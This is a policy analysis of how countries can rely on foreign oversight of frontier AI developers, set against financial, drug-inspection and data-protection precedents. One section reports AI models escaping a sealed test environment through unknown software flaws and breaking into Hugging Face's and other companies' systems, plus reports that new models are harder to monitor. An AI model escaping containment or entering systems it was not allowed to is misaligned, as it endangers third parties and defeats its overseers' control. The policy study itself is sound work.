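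Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. Access returned in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The US government approves access for a set of American organisations |
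| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls | The US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | American organisations, with access for foreign partners still under discussion |

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he also said that the department could reimpose them. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, advance copies of its threat reports, and notice of significant jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The announcement contains no such promises to other governments.

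Foreign users got a safer model from these talks. Anthropic trained a new automated filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A software firm in Nairobi got both the protection and the extra refusals, though Kenya's government took no part in the decision.

People disagree about whether the ban was justified. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code for one of them. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders also used the models. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by its response to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest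 AI models*).

Politics may also have played a part. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the ban as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as dangerous. But the feud is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the first users of GPT-5.6 were partners the government had approved. A foreign government had little chance of working out which explanation was right, since even Anthropic said the letter gave it no specific details of the security concern.

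European politicians reacted angrily to the ban. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or studying. Virkkunen called the ban "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

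Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance in 2013, compares the ban to that episode and argues that it "brands allies as adversaries". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) similarly warns that foreign governments could conclude they should not build their future on American AI. But the ban only strengthened an existing campaign. The Commission had proposed its "technological sovereignty" package earlier in June, and Kerry counts some 46 countries with their own publicly funded AI projects.

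The American government can evidently get a model switched off worldwide within hours. That should reassure a host country that worries about having to stop a dangerous model quickly in an emergency. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, the shutdown would have protected people in every country.

But American officials acted because they saw a threat to American security, and their rule treated users differently by nationality. The episode is no evidence that they would move as fast against a model that mainly endangered people abroad. It also gives a host country reason to plan for losing access to a model its hospitals use, even if it thinks American safety oversight is excellent.

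### The summer's break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment by using previously unknown software flaws. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The models then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

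Another incident came to light around the start of September, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents before the public heard about them, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Commission officials therefore did not have to wait for an American authority to tell them, but the AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time with which to follow up.

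Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $15 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office's capacity to use these powers is more doubtful. Fortune (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, though the EU was expanding the AI Office's team. In June, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued that EU law already covers most of what it needs to, including foreign developers, but that Europe lacked an AI Office able to evaluate dangerous cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' claims.

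On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. MLex (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. The requests asked how developers protect their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most powerful models had to answer additional questions. Before August, Mätzler had found the AI Office's approach "very cooperative". The Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, which could give it some information that developers would rather not share.

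OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews investigation, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

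*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies more questions in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

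The voluntary briefings in July had left the EU with incomplete information. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an earlier incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Act required a report, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. By November, the EU still did not seem to have a reliable count of incidents. That month, California alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 to the state's investigators. If the allegation is correct, California, a home authority with a subpoena, had learned more in two months than the EU had in nearly four.

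The EU's own law still clearly helped, because it let the AI Office reject an inadequate answer and ask again, which a country with no such law could not do. But asking again does not verify what a developer says. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

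### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. If that exemption covers the break-ins, the AI Office may have no case to bring, even if it gets better information about them.

Several lawyers think the exemption is a serious obstacle. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a company puts something on the market. An unreleased model that gets out of a laboratory has not been put on the market, even if it damages another company's systems. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, though he does not conclude that the office is powerless. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that after recent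 advances the Act "is not enough to regulate frontier AI models".

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. It told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market. It added that it would judge each incident separately. Its guidelines already treat internal use that way if it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

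The Commission has another argument, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not mean to test its models on Hugging Face's live systems, but the models ended up there. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The counterargument is that real-world testing normally means deliberate testing, and a court might hesitate to apply the phrase to an accident.

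The answer may well differ between the two OpenAI models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, an exemption for models that are not on the market would help OpenAI little, and the duty to manage risk throughout the model's life should apply. The case is harder for the unreleased model, because the Commission would have to show that OpenAI's internal use counted as placing it on the market, or that the attack meant the exemption no longer covered it.

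Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks that judging each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models. He argues that the danger arises when a model becomes technologically available, which may be well before its public launch.

Sources also disagree about what the AI Office could do if it won. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the office could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Scannell told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest real power is to impose fines. Soares describes a power to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which leaves open what happens if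 a developer refuses.

The point may not matter in practice for these incidents, since withdrawing an unreleased model from the European market would not stop it from running in a Californian laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators instead specify what they could require during development, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem. The AI Office could probably demand that for an unreleased model only under the broad reading of the Act. Under the narrow reading, the EU would depend on American authorities and the developers themselves for oversight at the stage when these break-ins happened.

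## How have regulators judged whether foreign oversight is good enough?

The EU came to depend on American oversight of frontier developers without formally judging it. In other fields, authorities had to judge a foreign regulator before relying on it, and they used quite different tests. An American financial regulator asked whether British rules achieve much the same results as its own. American drug officials watched European inspectors inspect factories. The EU's Court of Justice asked whether people keep close to the same rights when their data leaves Europe.

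### Comparing outcomes: London's swap dealers

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most of the American swaps market. Many of the dealers registered with it must hold a minimum amount of capital, which is money from shareholders and some long-term lenders that can absorb losses before the dealer's trading partners lose anything. Six of these dealers are London firms, four of them owned by American banks. All six are also supervised by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks and the largest investment firms. The CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection with Capital and Financial Reporting* (2024) lets such firms meet the American rules on capital and financial reporting by following the British ones.

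Under CFTC Regulation 23.106, a dealer, a trade association or a foreign regulator can apply. In this case, three trade associations applied in May 2021. Applicants must describe the aims of the foreign rules and how those rules deal with each element of the American rules, including how they calculate required capital and whether the method follows international standards. Applicants must also describe how well the foreign authority can supervise firms and enforce the rules.

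CFTC staff checked the application's claims against British law, then sent their own description of that law to the applicants for correction. The applicants had good reason to get the facts right, because an order based on a wrong description may be invalid. But their members wanted the order, so they had an equally good reason to be generous on matters of judgement.

The CFTC can then consider anything relevant, but the regulation names four factors:

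1. the scope and objectives of the foreign rules;
2. whether those rules achieve outcomes comparable to the American ones;
3. the foreign authority's ability to supervise firms and enforce the rules;
4. other facts, such as whether the two authorities have a cooperation agreement.

None of these has a pass mark. The CFTC asks whether the rules are comparable "in purpose and effect" and does not compare them line by line.

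For example, the American rules that the CFTC used for the comparison set three main minimum capital requirements, and a dealer must meet all of them.

| Minimum | American rule | British rule | The CFTC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | $20 million | £750,000 | Comparable only if the firm holds the equivalent of $20 million |
| Share of risk-weighted assets | 8 percent | 8 percent, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent | Comparable |
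| Share of the margin on uncleared swaps | 8 percent | No such rule, but a capital charge for operational risk and separate liquidity rules | Comparable |

The fixed amount was easy to deal with. The British minimum is less than a twentieth of the American one, so the CFTC made the American figure a condition of the order. All six firms already held more than that, so the condition probably cost them nothing.

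Risk-weighted assets are the total of a firm's assets and exposures, with riskier ones counting for more. The British rule requires more capital relative to this total, 10.5 percent, made up of the basic 8 percent and a buffer. The American rule requires more of the basic 8 percent to be common equity, the safest kind of capital, but the British buffer must be all common equity, which more than makes up the difference. A line-by-line comparison would have recorded two mismatches, even though the British rule is stricter overall.

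The last minimum, which is based on margin, is harder to compare. Margin is the collateral that a dealer would collect from its trading partners on swaps that do not go through a clearing house. The CFTC reasoned that its margin rule was only a rough proxy for operational, legal and liquidity risks, and that British law addresses the same risks in other ways. For example, British firms must keep enough liquid funds to make their payments through 30 days of stress.

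Whether that produces as much capital depends on the firm. Suppose a London dealer has risk-weighted assets of $10 billion under both countries' rules, so that Britain requires $1.05 billion of capital. If the margin on its uncleared swaps is $12 billion, the American rules require $960 million and the British rules are stricter. If the margin is $15 billion, the American requirement rises to $1.2 billion, and a firm that just satisfied the British rules would be $150 million short. (In reality the British total also counts some risks that the American one may leave out, which would narrow the gap.)

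Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the CFTC to check whether the British charges would cover the amounts the margin rule requires. The CFTC replied that a strict comparison of amounts was "not warranted", because its test concerns objectives and outcomes. This answer is weak, because the amount of capital a firm has to hold is about as close to an outcome as anything in this field. The CFTC already received financial filings from all six firms, so it could probably have made the comparison.

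The CFTC assessed the PRA's supervision mainly by looking at its legal powers. The PRA can demand information, inspect a firm on site, order it to hold more capital, remove its managers and withdraw its authorisation. The CFTC concluded that these powers amount to a comprehensive programme of oversight. In its published reasoning, the CFTC does not say how often the PRA had visited the six firms or punished anyone, and no commenter on the draft directly addressed this part of the analysis. The CFTC took limited risk because it attached 25 conditions and can still examine and punish the firms itself. But a host without those powers that used this method would learn mostly what the foreign supervisor is allowed to do.

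The order's finding applies to only one British authority, the PRA, and one set of rules. It covers only firms that the relevant British law binds, so a dealer cannot qualify by following the PRA's rules voluntarily. It also leaves out dealers whose capital Britain's Financial Conduct Authority supervises. Those dealers follow different rules, which the CFTC plans to assess separately.

The CFTC could compare the two countries' capital rules because both sets follow the Basel standards, which central banks and supervisors wrote together. Officials could compare 8 percent with 10.5 percent and know roughly what the difference meant. Frontier AI has no such shared standard, and California lets each developer set its own danger thresholds. A host could compare California's list of duties with the EU's, but it would struggle to tell which produces safer models.

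### Should a cooperation agreement be compulsory?

The CFTC considers a cooperation agreement with the foreign authority helpful but does not require one. It had none with the PRA when it approved the order, though staff were negotiating one. Until it was signed, CFTC staff could question the London firms directly but might not be able to discuss what they learned with the PRA, or agree with it on how to inspect the firms in London.

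The SEC, which regulates swaps linked to individual securities, requires an agreement with the foreign authority on supervision and enforcement. The SEC's *Notice of Substituted Compliance Application* explains how its rule 3a71-6 applied to Britain in 2021. The SEC must also find the foreign rules comparable, taking into account how effective the foreign authority's supervision and enforcement are. A foreign authority can apply only if it gives adequate assurances that no law or policy would stop its firms from giving the SEC access to their books or submitting to its inspections. When the SEC proposed the British order, it was still negotiating agreements with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, and it said that no firm could benefit from the order until those agreements were in place.

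All six London dealers are registered with both the SEC and the CFTC, so the same firms, under the same British supervisor, needed a signed agreement for one American regulator but not the other.

The SEC's approach seems better. An agreement takes much less work than a full assessment, and it shows whether the home authority will share what it knows, which a regulator can't learn from reading its statutes. It also need not cause much delay. The SEC issued its British order a little over four months after receiving a complete application, while the CFTC took just over three years on an application that covered fewer subjects.

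### Inspecting the inspectors: medicine factories

Drug authorities inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the rules that keep medicines pure and correctly dosed. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed that each would use the other's inspection reports instead of inspecting the same factories itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to decide, within three years, whether the inspection systems of the 15 countries then in the EU were equivalent to its own.

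The FDA planned to read each country's laws and procedures, visit to see whether officials followed them, and then assess how inspectors did their work. The agreement listed about 30 criteria, from the legal power to enter a factory to the training of inspectors. A country had to show that it met them consistently.

GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that more than eight months into the three years, the FDA had not worked out how to apply the criteria. Its officials had not identified which features of the American system a foreign one would need to share, and they expected the assessment teams to settle this while examining the first countries. The two sides also had different definitions of good manufacturing practice, so they agreed to keep both.

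The FDA expected to spend about $10 million on the agreement by the end of its first year in operation, including 125 staff-years. About $8 million of this was for the three-year assessment period, or more than $500,000 per country. The FDA had already spent roughly $3 million on negotiation and preparation, although this was an estimate from memory because the agency did not record staff time by project.

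Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the United States and the EU never completely implemented the 1998 terms on medicines, and that they disagreed over how far to protect companies' confidential information. *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, an article on a website for drug manufacturers, reports that some European countries had equivalent systems, but others could not show that their inspections were comparable to the FDA's. The EU refused to let the United States make agreements with individual members, so countries with weaker inspectorates held up those with stronger ones.

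Congress made a second attempt easier in 2012. A new law let the FDA recognise foreign authorities that were, in the FDA's words, "capable of conducting inspections that met U.S. requirements". It also let the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them, without first asking the company.

The new test was whether an authority was capable. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that a capable authority has the legal power to inspect, manages conflicts of interest properly, has enough money and trained inspectors, monitors the factories on its territory, and can act when medicines are unsafe. It does not have to copy the FDA's procedures. The EU kept the old word for its own side of the agreement, which calls the EU's review an "equivalence assessment" and the United States' review a "capability assessment" (EUR-Lex,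 2017).

The assessments began in 2014. Sweden's was the first audit that FDA officials observed, and the method worked like this:

1. Inspectors from Britain and Norway audited the Swedish authority under a programme in which European inspectorates check one another.
2. The auditors used 78 indicators, based on those of an international scheme to which more than 50 drug authorities belong, including the FDA. They also watched the authority's own inspectors at work in a drug factory.
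3. FDA officials observed the audit.
4. The FDA then did its own review. It read the relevant laws, conflict-of-interest policies, samples of inspection reports, inspectors' training records, the list of factories and the written procedures.
5. It decided on that authority alone, whatever it thought of the others.

By March 2017 the FDA had observed 14 such audits (RAPS, 2017). The agreement took effect that November, before the FDA had finished its assessments. Slovakia was the last country to pass, on 11 July 2019, more than 20 years after the original agreement came into force. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, assessing the 28 countries then in the EU took five years, or about one country every two months. The EU had only one American authority to assess and finished in June 2017.

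The FDA then began a new set of assessments for animal medicines, so it evidently did not consider a country's good record on human medicines sufficient. It had assessed 16 veterinary authorities by May 2023, and its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* now gives the total as 18.

This work gives the FDA the actual inspection reports, which it can discuss with the inspectors and use to draw its own conclusions. The FDA can also still send its own inspectors. Other agreements of this kind rest mainly on exchanging certificates, according to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020).

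The effort made sense because it could remove so many duplicate inspections. BioPharm International reports that the FDA inspected about 400 drug operations in the EU in 2016, and that only 5 percent of those inspections led to its most serious classification. Those inspectors could be more useful in countries where factories fail more often. A host country concerned with six or seven frontier developers would avoid far fewer inspections, although each would be much harder to do alone.

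Watching inspections is less reliable because inspectors are likely to be at their most careful when two foreign auditors and the FDA are present. Old inspection reports and training records are harder to improve for a visitor. Together, the observations and records are still much better evidence of real supervision than anything in the CFTC's order.

A host country can observe the home country's inspections only if the home country carries them out. California has given nobody the job of inspecting frontier laboratories, so a European official would have no state inspection to observe there. The nearest American equivalent is the federal testing centre, CAISI, and observing one of its voluntary evaluations could at least show a host how good the testers are.

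### Essential equivalence: data leaving the EU

The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries with "adequate" protection, and its judges decided what "adequate" means in a case that began with a complaint about Facebook. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that the company was sending his data to the United States, where files leaked by Edward Snowden suggested intelligence agencies could collect it. Ireland's data protection regulator, which was responsible for Facebook in Europe, did not investigate because it considered itself bound by the European Commission's earlier adequacy finding for the United States.

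The case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) the Court held that an adequate country is one that in fact gives people protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country may use different means, but they must prove effective in practice. Under the judgment and the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, the Commission has to answer four main questions:

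- What do the country's laws and international commitments require of organisations that handle personal data?
- Does an independent authority find and punish violations?
- How far can the state itself get at the data? The Court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life.
- What can an individual do about it? The Court held that a law violates the essence of the right to a judicial remedy if it offers people no legal way to see, correct or erase data about them.

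The American tests have no equivalent of the questions about surveillance and redress. The CFTC and the FDA considered whether the foreign government was a good supervisor, while the Court also considered whether it might be a threat.

Suppose a clinic in Lyon sends patient records to a company in country A. Country A has a strict privacy statute and a regulator that visits companies often and fines them heavily. Its intelligence service can also copy any foreigner's records in bulk, and foreigners cannot challenge this in court. Country A would fail the Court's test because of that surveillance, even though its supervision of companies would do very well under the methods of the CFTC or the FDA.

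Japan passed after adding protections for European data. The Commission announced in January 2017 that it would give priority to talks with Japan, and it adopted its finding two years later. Japanese law was close to the EU's but gave less protection in places, so Japan's data regulator issued extra binding rules for data arriving from Europe. The Japanese government also gave written assurances about access by police and security agencies, and set up a way for Europeans to complain about that access. Here the foreign state itself changed the rules, whereas the CFTC had closed its $20 million gap by placing a condition on individual firms. Only a host with a large market can expect a foreign state to change its rules.

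The Court requires the Commission to look at practice as well as law, but secret agencies' practice is the hardest to observe. No foreign official can sit in on an intelligence operation as the FDA sat in on a factory inspection, so the Commission depends on statutes, court rulings, published oversight reports and the other government's promises.

Even so, the question about the home government is useful for AI. In June 2026 the US government used a letter to cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. A host country that asked only how well American officials supervise developers would have missed this risk.

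### Cost, time and evidence

| | Comparable outcomes | Capable inspectors | Essential equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CFTC and British capital rules | FDA and European drug inspectorates | European Commission and Japan |
| Time | Three years for one set of rules | Five years for 28 countries, after a failed attempt | Two years for one country |
| Main cost | Legal and financial analysis, part of it done by the applicants | Staff time and travel; the FDA expected the first attempt to cost $10 million | Study of a whole legal system, including surveillance law, and negotiations between governments |
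| Law on paper | Most of the test | One part of the test | Most of the evidence |
| Supervision in practice | Little direct evidence | Officials observe it and read past inspection reports | The Court requires it, but outsiders can see only some of it |

The time each assessment took is weaker evidence about its method than it seems. The SEC's quick decision on Britain suggests that much of the CFTC's three years reflects its priorities or staffing. The FDA worked on several countries at once and could join audits that the Europeans were already running. Building an audit programme from nothing would presumably have taken far more resources.

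A small host country could have the resources to review foreign law as the CFTC did, especially if applicants draft the first version of the review. It probably could not send teams to every home authority. It might get the same evidence by joining an audit organised by other countries, as the FDA did in Sweden, but someone would first have to organise such an audit for frontier AI.

### Does an outcome test leave room for politics?

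Better Markets thought the CFTC's approach was "insufficiently rigorous". If officials judge two systems as a whole, they can always find that a strength in one place makes up for a gap in another, so no difference is ever large enough for the foreign system to fail. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a favourable decision reflects the evidence, pressure from banks or a wish to please an ally. Better Markets pointed out that both of Britain's main parties were promising "light touch" regulation to restore London as a financial centre after Brexit. It also saw the conditions as an admission that the British rules were not comparable. It wanted the CFTC to state the outcome it sought and show with evidence that the British rules produce it.

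The CFTC answered that capital rules are too complicated to compare line by line and that its method followed its own regulation and its practice since 2013. It said most of the 25 conditions only define which firms qualify or keep it informed, and five add obligations that match its own. It found nothing to support the charge of light-touch regulation. It also thought refusing the application would make firms duplicate work without making anyone safer.

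Some of this is convincing. Under a test of wording, Britain would have scored worse for having a stricter capital rule than the American one, and a country could pass by copying a statute it does not intend to enforce. Adding conditions is also more honest than ignoring a gap. But the CFTC's compliance with its own regulation does not show that the regulation is rigorous. On light-touch regulation, the CFTC cited a PRA statement that firm international standards help London to compete, but the PRA could be expected to say that.

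Politics also affected the agreement on drug factories, because the EU insisted on including every member. Some countries probably could have failed, at least for a time, even though all 28 eventually passed. Weak inspectorates had blocked the first attempt at an agreement for years, and the FDA considers whether an authority has finished correcting its problems when deciding which of that authority's past inspection reports to accept.

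The Commission has its own diplomatic and commercial reasons to find that a trading partner protects data well enough. The Court therefore told judges to review such findings strictly, and it has since rejected two of them, both about the United States. Strict court review is the strongest protection against a political decision in any of these cases, but it works only after somebody sues. One of the rejected findings, made in 2000, stood for 15 years before the Court ruled on Schrems's complaint.

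A host can limit political influence with less effort by deciding, before it assesses any country, what evidence would make it refuse. GAO made a similar request of the FDA in 1999, asking that the plan explain how officials would apply the criteria equally to every country. For its margin rule, the CFTC could have done this in one sentence stating the largest capital shortfall it would accept.

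## Can a company's own safety policy stand in for law?

The CFTC, the FDA and the European Commission were judging foreign governments, whereas frontier developers mostly offer host countries a safety policy that the company wrote and can rewrite. The CFTC would not accept such a policy, since its order excludes dealers that follow the British rules only voluntarily.

CFTC staff check this firm by firm. A dealer that wants to use the British order must first file a notice. The staff then confirm with the dealer that it is subject to the British rules, complies with them and answers to the British authority. The dealer can rely on the order only after the staff have confirmed this and sent a letter allowing it to do so.

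The order does not explain the bar, but the rest of the CFTC's test suggests a reason. The CFTC looks at how the foreign authority monitors dealers and disciplines those that break its rules, and the authority does neither for a dealer that follows its rules voluntarily. Suppose a London dealer that the PRA does not supervise adopts the PRA's capital rule and holds 10.5 percent, but its capital falls to 9 percent after a bad quarter. A PRA firm in that position would face a supervisor that can remove its managers. The unsupervised dealer can stop following the rule, and the CFTC would have to do the monitoring it hoped to leave to the PRA.

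A company can also volunteer for a scheme that binds it once it joins. The EU has accepted company commitments on personal data under two such schemes, with very different results.

### Safe Harbor: companies that certified themselves

From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from the EU by joining Safe Harbor. A company published a privacy policy based on seven principles, certified to the US Department of Commerce every year that it followed them, and named an independent body to handle complaints. The department kept a public list of members but did little to check their claims. The certification still had some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false one as a deceptive business practice.

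The European Commission's first review of Safe Harbor, in 2002, found that many members were not open enough about their privacy policies. In 2008 the Australian consultancy Galexia checked all 1,597 entries on the membership list for *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* and found that only 1,109 were current members. Only 348 of those, about 31 percent, met the basic requirements on enforcement and handling complaints. Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Galexia worked from public documents, so it could not tell how companies treated people's data.

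The Commission reviewed the scheme again in 2013, when it had 3,246 current members. About 10 percent of the companies that claimed to belong were not on the current list. The FTC had brought no Safe Harbor cases in the scheme's first nine years and ten cases since. Seven concerned false claims of membership. The other three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, concerned how the companies treated their users and ended in orders requiring outside privacy audits for 20 years.

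In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve more companies, including three American football teams, that had let their certifications lapse but still claimed to be members of the EU-US Safe Harbor scheme. By the time the EU's Court of Justice ended the scheme in 2015, the FTC had brought 39 cases. It generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so most of the settlements only required the company to stop making it.

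Anyone could have caught these false claims by comparing a company's website with the public list. If the authorities missed hundreds of them for years, they probably had little chance of noticing a company that renewed its certificate on time but ignored the principles.

### Binding corporate rules: a policy that a regulator approves

A multinational can also write one data policy for its whole group and ask a European data protection authority to approve it. Once the authority approves the policy, the group's European offices can send personal data to its offices elsewhere. These policies, called *binding corporate rules*, are probably the closest existing model for a host that wants to accept a developer's group-level safety policy. Article 47 of the General Data Protection Regulation lists what they must contain, including:

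- **Binding force:** every company in the group, and its employees, must follow the policy.
- **Individual rights:** people whose data the group transfers can enforce the policy themselves, complain to an authority or a court, and claim compensation.
- **Liability in Europe:** a group company in the EU accepts liability for violations by members outside it. It escapes liability only by proving that the member did not cause the damage.
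- **Audits:** the group audits its own compliance, reports the results to the parent company's board, and gives them to the authority on request.
- **Notice of changes:** the group records changes to the policy and reports them to the authority.
- **Notice of conflicting laws:** the group tells the authority about foreign legal requirements that could seriously undermine the policy.

Suppose a hotel group transfers a guest's passport scan from Madrid to Manila, where an employee leaks it. The guest can bring her claim against the Madrid company, which then has to prove that the Manila office was not responsible. She does not need to study Philippine law or the group's ownership chart. A regulator in country B would like the same arrangement with Tern, so that it does not have to work out which part of the company it can hold to a promise.

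Companies choose whether to apply for binding corporate rules, just as they chose whether to join Safe Harbor. But a regulator reviews and approves the policy before it takes effect, and someone in Europe is accountable for it afterwards. Approval is still better evidence of what the policy says than of what the company does each day, and the company can do much of the auditing itself.

Individual rights would also help less with AI safety than with data protection. A guest whose passport details leak knows, or can find out, that someone has harmed her. But if a developer skips a test for biological weapons risk and no harm follows, no particular person can sue. Enforcing a safety policy would therefore have to depend more on audits and on a regulator's power to punish violations before they cause harm.

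### Who controls the developers' policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy on severe risks from their models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and, for the other two companies, mainly on a November 2025 comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
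| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse them | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a danger threshold |
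| Outside checks | A yearly review of procedure; a full review of risk reports in some cases | Outside evaluators "when warranted"; security audits for more dangerous models | No formal audit of safeguards on released models |
| Who hears about a dangerous model | The public, through risk reports | The public, through summaries; no written duty to notify an outside body | "Appropriate" government authorities |

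No government has a vote on Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, but does not need its consent. OpenAI's leaders decide on changes to their framework in much the same way as they decide on releases.

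Host countries that use Chinese models often have even less to examine. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but it largely controls when they apply. A full review is required only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model covered by a risk report could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and if the public version of the report omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review.

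Once a review begins, the terms are fairly strict. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish their disagreements. The separate yearly check is narrower, covering only whether the company followed its procedures and not whether its safety decisions were right. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a review by Claude, the company's own model, which a host country could hardly count as independent.

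Anthropic has since gone beyond its policy. Its chief executive describes how the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These evaluators could see much more than someone who reads a finished report. But Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily, and a host country would need to know what the evaluators may tell foreign governments.

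### What did the companies add and remove?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

The most important change came in February 2026. According to the research organisation GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The February version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic considers necessary to keep catastrophic risk low is now in the second group, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

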